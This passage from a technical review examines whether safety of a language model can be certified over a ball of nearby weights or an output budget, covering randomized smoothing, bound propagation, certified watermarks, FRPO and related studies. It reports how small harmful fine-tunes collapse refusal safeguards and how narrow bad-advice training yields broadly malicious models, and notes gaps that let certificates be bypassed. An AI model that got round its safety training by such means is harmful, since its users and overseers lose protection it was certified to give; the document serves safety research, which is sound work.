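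| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a version trained on DeepSeek's answers | 359 | no score given | Chen and colleagues |

None of these distances isolates reinforcement learning. The 26 covers everything that Qwen's developer did to turn the pretrained model into an assistant.

The harmful fine-tunes in the table are closer to the original than the harmless ones, so no single radius can include all the harmless models and exclude the harmful ones. A ball around Qwen2.5-7B that includes even the closer Alpaca fine-tune, at 0.25, also includes the AdvBench fine-tune, at 0.071. A ball wide enough for the developer's own 1M version also includes the pretrained model, which has had no refusal training.

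Rounding makes the problem worse. Even rounding to 8 bits moves the weights of a model this size by a distance of about 10, more than a hundred times as far as the AdvBench fine-tune does. Measuring each change relative to the norm of the weights doesn't help. If a typical weight is 0.02, a 7-billion-weight model has a norm of about 1,700, and the AdvBench fine-tune moves the weights by only about 0.004% of that.

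The table doesn't show that harmful data moves a model less than harmless data under the same training, because Chen and colleagues used a lower learning rate (the size of each training step) for AdvBench than for Alpaca and trained on AdvBench for only a few steps. Raising the learning rate 3.3-fold increased the Alpaca distance 12.6-fold. Chen and colleagues also gave no safety score for the exact AdvBench model in the table, though they describe its safeguards as collapsing.

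The confounds matter much less for a safety certificate than for detecting harmful fine-tuning by how far it moves the weights. One unsafe model at a distance of 0.071 rules out every certified radius of 0.071 or more, regardless of how that model was produced.

Lu, Sha and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because the harmful score in their experiment rose from 8% to 73% while the distance stayed almost constant. Training kept changing the weights, but the unsafe model it produced was about as far from the original as a fairly safe one. At that distance, an inspector could have learned almost nothing about the model's safety from how far it had moved.

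Both basin studies reach more hopeful conclusions, but they use "inside the basin" in different senses. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning stays inside the basin. They drew that basin in a plane through the original model and two fine-tuned ones, and counted a point as inside if the model there was safe, so their conclusion is nearly true by definition. Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tunes stay inside the basin because they move less than 251, the distance at which random changes start to do damage. Their own table includes an exception, the version trained on DeepSeek's answers, which moved 359. The AdvBench fine-tune is unsafe even though it is deep inside the basin in Chen and colleagues' sense.

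### Giving the domain a different shape

If distance matters less than direction, a publisher could replace the ball with a stretched shape, wide in harmless directions and narrow in dangerous ones. Some evidence suggests that such directions exist. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly. The weights drifted steadily in directions associated with unsafe behaviour, and most of the loss of safety came only after they had drifted a good deal.

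*AsFT* defines the alignment direction as the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its unaligned base model. In its experiments, models stayed safe when their weights moved far along this direction, but quickly became unsafe when the weights moved along directions learned from harmful data. The method therefore penalises the part of each fine-tuning update perpendicular to the alignment direction. In tests on Llama-2-7B with up to 20% harmful training data, this penalty cut the average share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1% without reducing accuracy on the customer's task.

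That result is useful for training, but the geometric explanation is doubtful. As evidence that harmful updates are perpendicular to alignment, *AsFT* reports an average cosine of 0.0006 between them (0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel), compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But almost any two directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If the directions cover all 7 billion weights, chance alone gives a cosine of around 0.00001, so the random directions in this comparison were presumably not evenly spread.

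More importantly, practically every random direction is perpendicular to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that random directions are safe over a long distance. So being perpendicular to alignment can't be what makes a direction dangerous. The alignment direction isn't safe without limit either, since following it backwards leads to the unaligned model.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a set of directions specific to safety in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find one. They took the weight change from alignment, ranked its directions by size, and treated the largest as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems and, separately, on harmful answers. The candidate subspace contained the same share of both updates. When they kept only the part of each update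 inside it, the maths update was more useful and the harmful update more harmful than when they used a random subspace of the same size. Any training seems to have a large effect in these directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the reverse, training on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers and then removing the part of the update inside the subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and maths ability. *AsFT* may have avoided the loss in ability because it applies its penalty during training, when the model can still find another way to learn the task, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues changed the update after training.

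For a stretched domain to work, the dangerous directions would also have to be few. Lu, Sha and colleagues tested this by confining harmful training to small, randomly chosen sets of directions. The training restored harmful behaviour in every trial. This result is compatible with single random directions being safe, because even a small random subspace of a large model has thousands of dimensions, and training can find a combination of them that restores the behaviour.

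*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found that models misaligned by different narrow datasets had changed in similar directions, and that models on the straight line between two of them were also misaligned. Training tends to favour these directions, but they need not be the only ones that cause misalignment. A publisher who narrowed the domain in these directions would exclude the misaligned models that people have found so far, but would still have to prove that the rest of the domain was safe.

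A separate limit for each layer has another weakness. For small changes, the change in a layer's output is roughly

ΔW·h + W·Δh

where W is the layer's weight matrix and h is the activations it receives. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to argue that limits on weights alone are insufficient, because they control only the first term. The second term arises from changes to earlier layers. A sound certificate over all the layers would have to account for it, but a publisher who set each layer's limit by testing that layer alone would miss it.

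### Specialists in the neighbourhood

Safety scores only partly describe the models in a ball, since models with similar scores may behave quite differently. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise of 0.005 per weight to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and counted how often the modified model did better at a task than the original. This happened more often with larger models. They describe large models as surrounded by a thicket of specialists.

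They tested 500 random changes on seven tasks in maths, coding, creative writing and chemistry. A change that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, and this specialisation also increased with model size. They then made up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and combined their answers by voting. This method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods using the same amount of computing.

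For a model with 7 billion weights, noise of 0.005 has an L2 length of about 418, well beyond the 251 that Chen and colleagues give for the basin. In the one random direction they plotted, noise of this size cut Qwen2.5-7B's coding score from 0.88 to 0.45. This is consistent with the specialists, because a few random changes can help even where a typical one does damage. None of the seven tasks tests safety, but if random changes can produce models that are better at chemistry and worse at maths, a publisher shouldn't assume that every model in a large ball behaves the same way.

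In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains but found a simpler explanation for them. Changing only one of the model's blocks of layers recovered much of the improvement. They then left the weights unchanged and instead altered the scores that a language model gives every possible token (a word or part of a word) before choosing the next one. They gave each copy of the model its own random set of small additions to these scores, and used the same set each time that copy chose a token, for every question. They then selected the best copies and let them vote as before.

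With OLMo-3-7B, this raised accuracy on a set of maths problems from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random changes to all the weights with the same number of copies. On a number puzzle called Countdown, sampling varied answers from the unchanged model and taking a vote gave 92.1%, while the thicket method gave 91.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from varied answers, selection and voting, which don't require experts hidden in the nearby weights, though Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that such experts exist.

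The experiment also exposes a gap in any domain defined by weights. Altering a model's token scores can change its behaviour even though the weight distance from the original is zero. A certificate therefore has to specify the software that turns weights into answers, or it will appear to cover systems nobody has checked.

### One vector per layer

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, published in November, asked how much of what a model gains from fine-tuning depends on the input. If ΔW is LoRA's change to a weight matrix, z(x) is the list of activations that the matrix receives for input x, and μ is the average of z(x) over many inputs, then LoRA's addition to the matrix's output splits into two parts:

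ΔW·z(x) = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(z(x) − μ)

The first part is the same for every input. Across 18 models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, keeping only this constant part preserved 85% of LoRA's gain on average. On four traits, which required answers in a given language, persona or format, it preserved 88%. Removing the constant part left only 33% of the gain on those traits.

Gröger and colleagues then trained the constant part directly, as one vector per layer added to the activations of every input. Average accuracy on the 17 tasks was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method trained about 40,000 parameters, while LoRA trained 9.2 million. They conclude that the original model already has most of the ability, and that fine-tuning mainly pushes it into a state where it uses that ability.

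If the same is true of harmful personas, it is less surprising that fine-tuning can produce them by moving the weights a short distance. Training would only have to select a malicious character that the model could already play. This is an extrapolation, because Gröger and colleagues measured whether answers showed the requested trait, not whether they were safe. But it fits the earlier findings on persona vectors and the "toxic persona" feature.

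Of the 18 models, 13 have no bias terms, so their files contain no weights that could store the added vectors. A certificate that limits changes to the listed weights would therefore not cover this kind of fine-tuning. To cover it, the publisher would have to treat the missing vectors as extra weights that start at zero and give them their own radius.

Gröger and colleagues also measured how precisely a vector has to be set. Across nine behaviours, at least 90% of the gain remained when they scaled the vector to anywhere between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained length, or turned it by up to 34 degrees. Each behaviour thus occupies a region of settings. They explain the thickets by the size of these regions, since random noise produces a specialist when it lands in a wide enough region. In their version of the search, with 300 random changes per model, the three behaviours with the narrowest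 regions never turned up in any model, although training on examples had produced all three. An inspector who samples random models from a ball could likewise miss a persona that training on a customer's data would easily produce.

### Broad misalignment is easier to reach than narrow

Limiting the rank of the weight change doesn't exclude harmful personas from the domain. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one LoRA adapter. Researchers later induced misalignment with rank-one adapters in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. The original method multiplies the adapter's output by a large constant, so the weight change may still have a large L2 norm.

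*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) repeated the rank-one experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice and found that the effect depended on details of the training data. The effect may therefore be less reliable than the first results suggested, which is somewhat reassuring for a customer whose data is slightly flawed. A certificate still fails if the ball contains a single model that shows the effect.

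A model trained on harmful examples in a narrow field, such as bad medical advice, can learn to give bad advice only in that field, or it can become malicious in general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared these two outcomes in a post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, and a conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026).

A model can learn the narrow version, but keeping it narrow required a penalty on KL divergence. Removing the penalty and continuing training made the model malicious in general. The general version also fitted the training examples better, even after accounting for the norm of the change, and it was more stable when the weights were perturbed.

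It is odd that a generally malicious model is better at giving bad medical advice than one trained to do only that. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that the narrow model has to recognise when a question is medical and is penalised heavily in training whenever it fails, while the general model doesn't need to make that distinction. Whatever the reason, the result weakens the hope that a small radius will at least keep the damage narrow. If general malice fits the examples better for a given amount of movement, a customer who trains on bad medical advice within a tight distance limit is more likely to get a generally malicious model than one that only gives bad medical advice.

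## Computing a certificate over a ball of weights

Even a tiny ball contains far more models than anyone could test, so the publisher has to prove something about all of them at once. Researchers mainly use two methods. Bound propagation takes the permitted range of every weight and calculates the range of outputs the network could produce. It has worked only on small networks or on single layers of larger ones. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the weights, measures the average score of many noised copies, and calculates how fast that average could fall as the weights move. It works on networks of any size, but its guarantee applies to the noised copies.

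### Bound propagation

Suppose a hidden unit multiplies an input of 1 by a weight of 0.5. If the weight may move by up to 0.1, the unit's value h lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the next layer multiplies h by a weight of 1 that may also move by up to 0.1, the output of every network in the box lies between 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 1.1 × 0.6 = 0.66.

The ranges become too wide when two parts of a network depend on the same weight. Suppose two units both copy h, and the output is their difference. The true output is always 0, but subtracting one range from the other gives −0.2 to 0.2, because the method ignores that both copies rise and fall together. The method is still sound, since the range contains the true output. But the excess width grows from layer to layer, until the range includes failures that no network in the box would produce.

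In 2020, Weng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, reduced the slack by tracking straight lines above and below each unit's output instead of a pair of numbers. If the input y to a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

u/(u − l) · y ≤ max(0, y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l)

For l = −1 and u = 1, the two lines are 0.5y and 0.5y + 0.5. Combining these lines through the layers gives a lower bound on the score of the correct label and an upper bound on the score of every other label. A search then finds the largest L∞ radius at which these bounds guarantee that the correct label scores highest. When several layers change at once, the method also uses plain ranges, which are looser.

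Weng and colleagues tested fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers. The table shows their results for a 10-layer network trained on MNIST. It also shows how large the weight changes were in an actual attack that altered a single layer to cause specific errors chosen in advance.

| Layer changed | Certified L∞ radius | Largest weight change in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |
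| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |

Between layer 10 and layer 7, the certified radius shrinks about 4,000-fold, while the size of the attack shrinks by less than half. The attack may not have been the smallest possible, but the comparison suggests that most of the decline comes from slack in the certification method rather than real fragility. The radius falls by a factor of at least 11 with each extra layer. At that rate, a certificate for the first layer of a 30-layer network would have a radius far smaller than the smallest change computers can represent in a typical weight.

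Later work has extended the approach without removing this limit. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounds the gap between the top two labels when one layer's weights move within an L∞ ball. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues went back to plain ranges, which take at most four times as much computation as running the network once. This is little enough for a computer to search for a large safe box by widening the weights' intervals and narrowing them whenever the worst-case score falls too low.

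A customer can then train the model however they like, as long as they finish by moving every weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end. This guarantees that the final model is in the box, whatever data the customer used, but the model may lose some of what it learned. The biggest boxes were not the most useful, because as the search went on, it kept widening the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights needed for the next task stayed almost fixed. The researchers therefore saved boxes from early in the search and let the customer use whichever suited the new task best.

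Their MNIST network had two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. On CIFAR-10, they used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, but allowed only its last layer to change after the first task. They warn that in deep networks the early layers can become effectively frozen, because a small interval there produces a very wide range of outputs.

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, take a shorter route. Let γ be the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the correct label and its closest rival, and let L be a limit on how fast the scores can change as the weights move. Any change Δ that flips the label must then satisfy

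‖Δ‖ ≥ γ / (√2 · L)

in L2 distance. For one CIFAR-10 image on ResNet-18, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, which gives a radius of 0.0032. But they estimated L from the network's sensitivity at its current weights, and a proof would need a limit that holds throughout the ball. The limits that people can prove may grow exponentially with depth. For Phi-2, a small language model, Evans and Tanner also approximated the network by a linear one, and they describe the result as a sensitivity analysis and not a formal certificate.

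The problem is even harder for language models, because they generate text one token at a time and each token depends on the earlier ones. A proof therefore has to cover every answer that any model in the ball might give.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing ignores the layers altogether. Let S be a safety score between 0 and 1. Make many copies of the model, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of each copy, and average the copies' scores. This average is the smoothed score. If it is p at the released weights, and fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, then

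smoothed score after the move ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ )

where ‖Δ‖ is the L2 length of the move. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below t. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ(1.28) is 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

The proof finds the worst possible S. Before the move, the noised copies form a cloud centred on θ, and the move shifts the centre to θ + Δ without changing the cloud's shape. We know only that S averages p over the original cloud. Its average over the shifted cloud is lowest when its high scores lie where the original cloud is dense compared with the shifted one. The ratio of the original density to the shifted density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of Δ, and it falls steadily in that direction. The worst possible S therefore gives 1 to every model less than some distance c in the direction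 of Δ, and 0 to every model beyond it.

Measured in that direction, the original cloud has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The share of it below c is Φ(c/σ). This share must equal p, so c = σΦ⁻¹(p). The shifted cloud has the same spread but its mean is ‖Δ‖, so the share of it below c is

Φ( (c − ‖Δ‖)/σ ) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ )

which is the bound. If the smoothed score must stay at or above a threshold τ, the certified radius is

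ε = σ · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ) )

For τ = 0.5 the second term is zero, so the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). A strict threshold makes the radius much smaller. With p = 0.999 and τ = 0.99, it is only 0.76σ. More noise makes σ larger but usually makes p smaller, so the publisher has to choose the noise level that best balances the two.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of layers or weights, so the method can handle a language model. But the bound is calculated as if every move were in the worst direction. It can't be improved using p and σ alone, because the worst-case S in the proof is a possible score function. A larger radius would require more information about how the model's score varies with its weights.

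Chen and colleagues trace the bound to Cohen and colleagues' 2019 work on images, in which the noise is added to the pixels. Nobody can calculate p exactly, so certifiers estimate it by sampling and replace it with a lower limit that holds with stated confidence. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that this takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for large models. Mangal and colleagues note that, to save time, researchers usually test such methods on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images. For a weight certificate, the publisher has to do the sampling only once per release, although it requires repeatedly adding fresh noise to the entire model.

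Adding noise to a model's weights doesn't by itself certify the model against changes to those weights. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) smooths a language model's parameters, but its guarantee covers changes to the input text, so it gives no radius within which a customer could safely fine-tune.

### A certified watermark

Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, used noise in the weights to certify a watermark over a ball of image classifiers. The watermark lets an owner recognise a stolen model. During training, the owner adds a "trigger set" of odd images with prearranged labels, such as pictures with text printed over them that all get the same label. An independently trained classifier is very unlikely to give those labels, so one that gives most of them is probably a copy.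 Thieves try to erase the watermark by training the stolen model further. The score S is the share of the trigger set that receives its prearranged label.

Other researchers had computed the smallest change that removes a watermark, but according to Bansal and colleagues, that exact method could handle only a network with 150 hidden units. The new certificate uses smoothing to cover all of ResNet-18. It takes the median score of 10,000 noised copies instead of the mean. By the same reasoning as before, moving the weights a distance ε can't lower the median below the original copies' score at percentile Φ(−ε/σ), which is the 16th percentile when σ = 1 and ε = 1.

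An ordinary classifier would lose its watermark under that much noise. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 on each weight has an L2 length of about 3,300, more than 3,000 times the radius it helps to certify. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained the watermark on noised copies of the model. This roughly doubled the computing time and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86.0%. Raising σ from 1 to 1.2 increased the certified watermark accuracy at radius 1 from 51% to 98% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about two more points. Training with the same settings failed at σ = 1.5.

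To decide what radius was worth certifying, Bansal and colleagues considered which altered models an owner needs to cover. A thief has no use for a broken classifier, so a *perfect* threat model would contain exactly the models that perform about as well as the original. Nobody can specify that set, so researchers use one of two substitutes. A *sufficient* threat model contains only working models but omits some, while a *necessary* one contains every working model but also includes some broken ones. Bansal and colleagues aimed for a sufficient one, using the "minimal requirement" argument familiar from image research.

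They then searched the ball for the change that most reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The table shows these results alongside the certified watermark accuracy for σ = 1.

| L2 radius | Certified watermark accuracy | Lowest ordinary accuracy found in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 85.8% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 80.5% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 76.2% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 67.1% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 56.1% |
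| 1.4 | 0% | 32.0% |
| 1.8 | 0% | 8.4% |

If a working classifier needs at least 80% accuracy, every classifier in the ball works up to a radius of about 0.6. At 1.8, the ball includes a classifier that scores below the 10% expected from guessing. Bansal and colleagues conclude that certifying a radius beyond 1.8 would be meaningless, and that a certified radius of around 1 is substantial by comparison.

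The certified radius is small compared with how far training moves the weights. In one epoch (a single pass through the training data), attacks moved the weights by about 2 to 3 units at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by about 18 to 20 units at a rate of 0.001. Bansal and colleagues estimate that an attacker would leave the certified ball within 0.03 to 0.3 epochs.

The models outside the ball were often good. Ten epochs of fine-tuning at the lower rate moved the CIFAR-10 classifier by 8.45. In a separate test, four fine-tuning methods, each run for up to 100 epochs, raised its accuracy by 0.3 to 4 percentage points because the attacker had new data to train on. Bansal and colleagues don't give distances for those four, but retraining the whole network for that long would almost certainly move it further than 1.8. A ball of radius 1.8 therefore contains a useless classifier and excludes some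 that are better than the original. A radius small enough to exclude the useless classifiers would exclude even more of the good ones, so no radius separates the two as the owner wants.

Bansal and colleagues defend L2 distance partly because stronger attacks on watermarks moved the weights further. Language-model safety doesn't follow the same pattern, since the harmful fine-tunes measured so far moved the weights less than the harmless ones did.

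### The bound for a language model

Chen and colleagues applied smoothing to Qwen2.5-7B, with S as the share of AdvBench requests that the model handles safely. Their main text uses σ = 0.003 and a smoothed score of at least 0.9. The bound then falls to 0.5 at a distance of

0.003 × 1.28 = 0.0038

The paper's appendix instead gives the chosen σ as 0.03, ten times as large, which would extend this distance to 0.038. The smaller value is probably correct, because it matches the basin size of 251 in the paper's table of distances and because the model had lost its coding ability at noise levels far below 0.03. The next table gives the guaranteed smoothed score for both values, starting from p = 0.9.

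| L2 distance | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.00384 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 0.0384 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.071 (the AdvBench fine-tune) | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 (the closer Alpaca fine-tune) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A single step of training can go far beyond these distances. Most fine-tuning uses an algorithm called Adam, which scales its steps so that the first one moves every weight by about the learning rate, however weak the training signal. Qwen2.5-7B has 7.6 billion weights, so a full-parameter step at a learning rate of 0.00001 has a length of about

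0.00001 × √7,600,000,000 = 0.87

which is more than 200 times the radius of 0.0038.

Real first steps may be shorter than this formula gives, because many training runs begin with a lower learning rate and raise it gradually, and because weights stored in 16 bits can lose very small changes to rounding. After ten steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, the AdvBench fine-tune had moved only 0.071, which is still 18 times the radius but slightly less than the 0.087 the formula gives for one step. One of these effects may explain the difference.

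Taking more samples barely increases the radius. Chen and colleagues used 100,000. If every sample had been safe, they could have concluded with 99% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 19,000. This gives Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 3.9, so the radius would be 3.9σ, or 0.012. Doubling that radius at the same σ would take about 10¹⁵ samples, all of them safe. With σ = 0.03, 100,000 safe samples would give a radius of 0.12, large enough to include the AdvBench fine-tune but neither Alpaca fine-tune.

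Chen and colleagues report that none of the fine-tunes they measured falls inside the guaranteed region, whose radius they put at 0.01. They explain that the guarantee has to cover the worst direction, while ordinary training usually moves the weights in a less harmful one. This reasonably explains why many fine-tunes outside the region do no harm. But the argument that those fine-tunes are safe then depends on measurements of typical directions, because the theorem provides almost no protection at those distances.

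They also argue that the gap should close as models grow. Larger models have wider basins, so they tolerate a larger σ, and the guaranteed radius grows in proportion. Larger models should also need smaller weight changes to learn a new task. For this they cite the theory of "lazy training", in which the distance the weights must move shrinks towards zero as a network becomes infinitely wide. All useful fine-tuning of a big enough model might then fit inside the guaranteed radius. They concede that current models have not reached that point, and that safety will need other methods until they do.

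Basins do get wider as models grow, at least between the Qwen models tested. The claim that larger models need shorter moves is less secure in practice, because at a fixed learning rate the length of an Adam step grows with the square root of the number of weights. Customers would have to lower their learning rates as models grew, or the moves would get longer. A more basic problem is that if a larger model can learn a customer's task with a smaller move, it can presumably learn a harmful lesson with a smaller move too. Wider basins help only if their radius grows faster than the most damaging changes shrink.

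A publisher might obtain a larger radius by covering fewer directions. Suppose customers could change only a million numbers, each moving the weights along a fixed direction of unit length at right angles to the others. The smoothing bound would stay the same, but the noise would be spread over far fewer directions. If the model tolerated the same total length of noise as before, 251, then σ could be 0.251 and the radius at p = 0.9 would be about 0.32. An experiment would have to test whether the model tolerates noise concentrated in this way. Ordinary LoRA wouldn't qualify, because it learns both of its matrices, so its directions aren't fixed in advance.

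### The smoothed model and the deployed one

Even inside the certified radius, the guarantee applies to the average score of noised copies of the fine-tuned model, but the customer normally runs the model without noise. An unsafe model surrounded by safe ones could have an excellent average score, because the noise would almost never produce that exact model.

The two scores diverged widely in the watermark experiments. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at the lower learning rate, the smoothed watermark accuracy was still 100%, while the unsmoothed classifier gave the prearranged labels only 9.4% of the time. Another attack reduced the smoothed accuracy to 0% but left the unsmoothed accuracy at 27%. This gap matters less for a watermark than for a chatbot. An owner with access to the weights can add the noise when checking for theft, but a chatbot's users get their answers from whichever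 version is running.

Chen and colleagues suggest serving a noised model. In practice, they say, one random draw of noise gives results similar to an average over many. They support this with a theorem that limits how far the score of a single draw, S(θ + noise), can fall below the smoothed score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

L · σ · √(2 ln(1/δ))

where L is a limit on how fast the *unsmoothed* score can change as the weights move. But the lack of such a limit is the reason for smoothing in the first place. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its benchmark score jumps whenever a small change in the weights turns a safe answer into an unsafe one, and no finite L exists.

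A weaker guarantee holds without L. If the average score of the noised copies is 0.99, at most 10% of them can score below 0.9, since otherwise the average would be lower. A publisher could also draw new noise for every conversation, so that the average over conversations matched the smoothed score. This is feasible if the publisher runs customers' models on its own servers, but a customer who has downloaded the weights can leave the noise out. Even noise of 0.003 per weight also makes Qwen2.5-7B worse at coding.

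A judge that counts gibberish as safe is an even bigger problem with smoothing, because a publisher could add enough noise to destroy the model, measure a smoothed score close to 1, and certify a very large radius. Counting incoherent answers as failures would prevent this.

The guarantee also covers only a benchmark average. A smoothed score of 0.5 on AdvBench would allow the model to comply with half of the harmful requests, and the bound doesn't say which half. To give each context its own limit, the publisher could apply the theorem to each one separately. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of a harmful answer, anywhere in the ball. The failure rate at the centre then has to be much lower, and the rule of three gives the number of clean samples needed to show this with 95% confidence:

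| Certified radius | Failure rate required at the centre | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.044% | about 6,800 |
| 2σ | 0.00076% | about 400,000 |
| 3σ | 0.000005% | about 60 million |

The numbers in the table are for one context. For 95% confidence that the limits hold for 1,000 contexts at once, each context would need about 3.3 times as many samples. At σ = 0.003, the largest radius in the table is 0.009, about an eighth of the distance to the AdvBench fine-tune.

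## Using a budget on outputs instead of weights

The radius that smoothing certifies for Qwen2.5-7B is less than 1/200 the length of one ordinary training step, so a publisher might try limiting changes in the model's answers instead. Two files that compute the same function have a KL divergence of zero, so sign flips, rescaled layers and rotated weights that preserve the function use none of this budget. An output budget also covers every method of changing a model, including those that a limit on weights misses, such as adding a vector to each layer's activations or altering the token scores. Rounding to 8 bits moves the weights much further than some harmful fine-tunes, but it should use little of the output budget because it barely changes the answers.

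Anyone can check whether a model is inside a ball of weights by subtracting one file from another, but proving that every model in the ball is safe is very hard. With an output budget, a short formula gives the worst case, but it can be very hard to check that a particular model stays within the budget.

### Training against the worst model within the budget

Sabbaghi and colleagues call their method FRPO. It prepares a model P for the worst model Q within an output budget of ρ. Trying every such Q would be hopeless, but the search has an exact solution. If r is the reward for an answer, the lowest average reward within the budget is the largest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

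−λ · E[ ln E( e^(−r/λ) ) ] − λρ

where the inner average is over P's own answers to one prompt and the outer average is over prompts. The worst Q multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(−r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so bad answers become more common at the expense of good ones. When rewards vary little, the formula is close to

average reward − √(2ρ × variance of the reward)

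FRPO therefore penalises a model that is usually safe but occasionally terrible, because a small shift in probability could make the terrible answers common.

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either FRPO or GRPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method that FRPO modifies. After further fine-tuning on Alpaca, the FRPO models refused more HarmBench requests than any other model in the comparison, including versions of Llama-3 that other researchers had trained to resist misuse. After fine-tuning on maths problems, the FRPO models were safer than the GRPO models, and the FRPO version of Mistral had learned as much maths as the GRPO version (56.2% against 55.5%). But the FRPO models still became less safe during maths training, and reinforcement learning on helpfulness made every model less safe.

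FRPO also protected abilities other than safety. A maths model's test score fell from 73.0% to 42.3% after GRPO training followed by fine-tuning on code, but only to 64.5% with the best FRPO setting. Sabbaghi and colleagues also tried a method that trains for robustness within an L2 ball of weights. It preserved safety better than plain GRPO but not as well as FRPO, though they tested it only at its default radius.

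### How much of the budget fine-tuning uses

To choose a budget, Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral in 48 ways, varying the dataset, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and whether they used LoRA. Most of the resulting models diverged from the original by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token. Beyond 0.3, the models' helpfulness collapsed. Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion weights showed a similar pattern after maths training.

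This is better evidence for a domain than anyone has offered for a weight radius, because it links the limit to models that customers would want to keep. But a saboteur may accept a less helpful model. Both datasets were also harmless, and safety was already declining below 0.3.

The figure of 0.3 is per token, whereas ρ in the formula limits the divergence over a whole answer. Sabbaghi and colleagues put the per-token figures into the formula when choosing λ. By their approximation, λ should be the standard deviation of the reward (about 0.07) divided by √(2ρ), so their preferred λ of 0.2 corresponds to a budget of about 0.06 nats per answer. A 200-token answer at 0.3 nats per token has a budget of 60 nats, about a thousand times as much. FRPO's benefits are real, but they don't show that a model is safe throughout the set that the larger budget allows.

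### Does divergence predict damage?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked what determines how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) for the same gain on the new task. KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

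Shenfeld and colleagues could compare predictors more precisely in a small image network, where KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%, even though one of them used the Fisher metric. They then worked out which set of correct labels would move the network's outputs least and trained it on those. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

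Other studies support the general pattern but find it less reliable. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measured a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting in language models, which accounts for only about 27% of the variation. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, compared 256 fine-tuned variants of six models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They counted how often each variant changed its answers on subjects the fine-tuning wasn't supposed to affect. The ranking by divergence closely matched the ranking by unwanted changes (a rank correlation of 0.94). Still, variants with a divergence of 0.01 to 0.03 nats changed between 1.4% and 5.2% of those answers. A correlation like this is good enough for choosing between training methods, but it doesn't provide the bound that a certificate needs.

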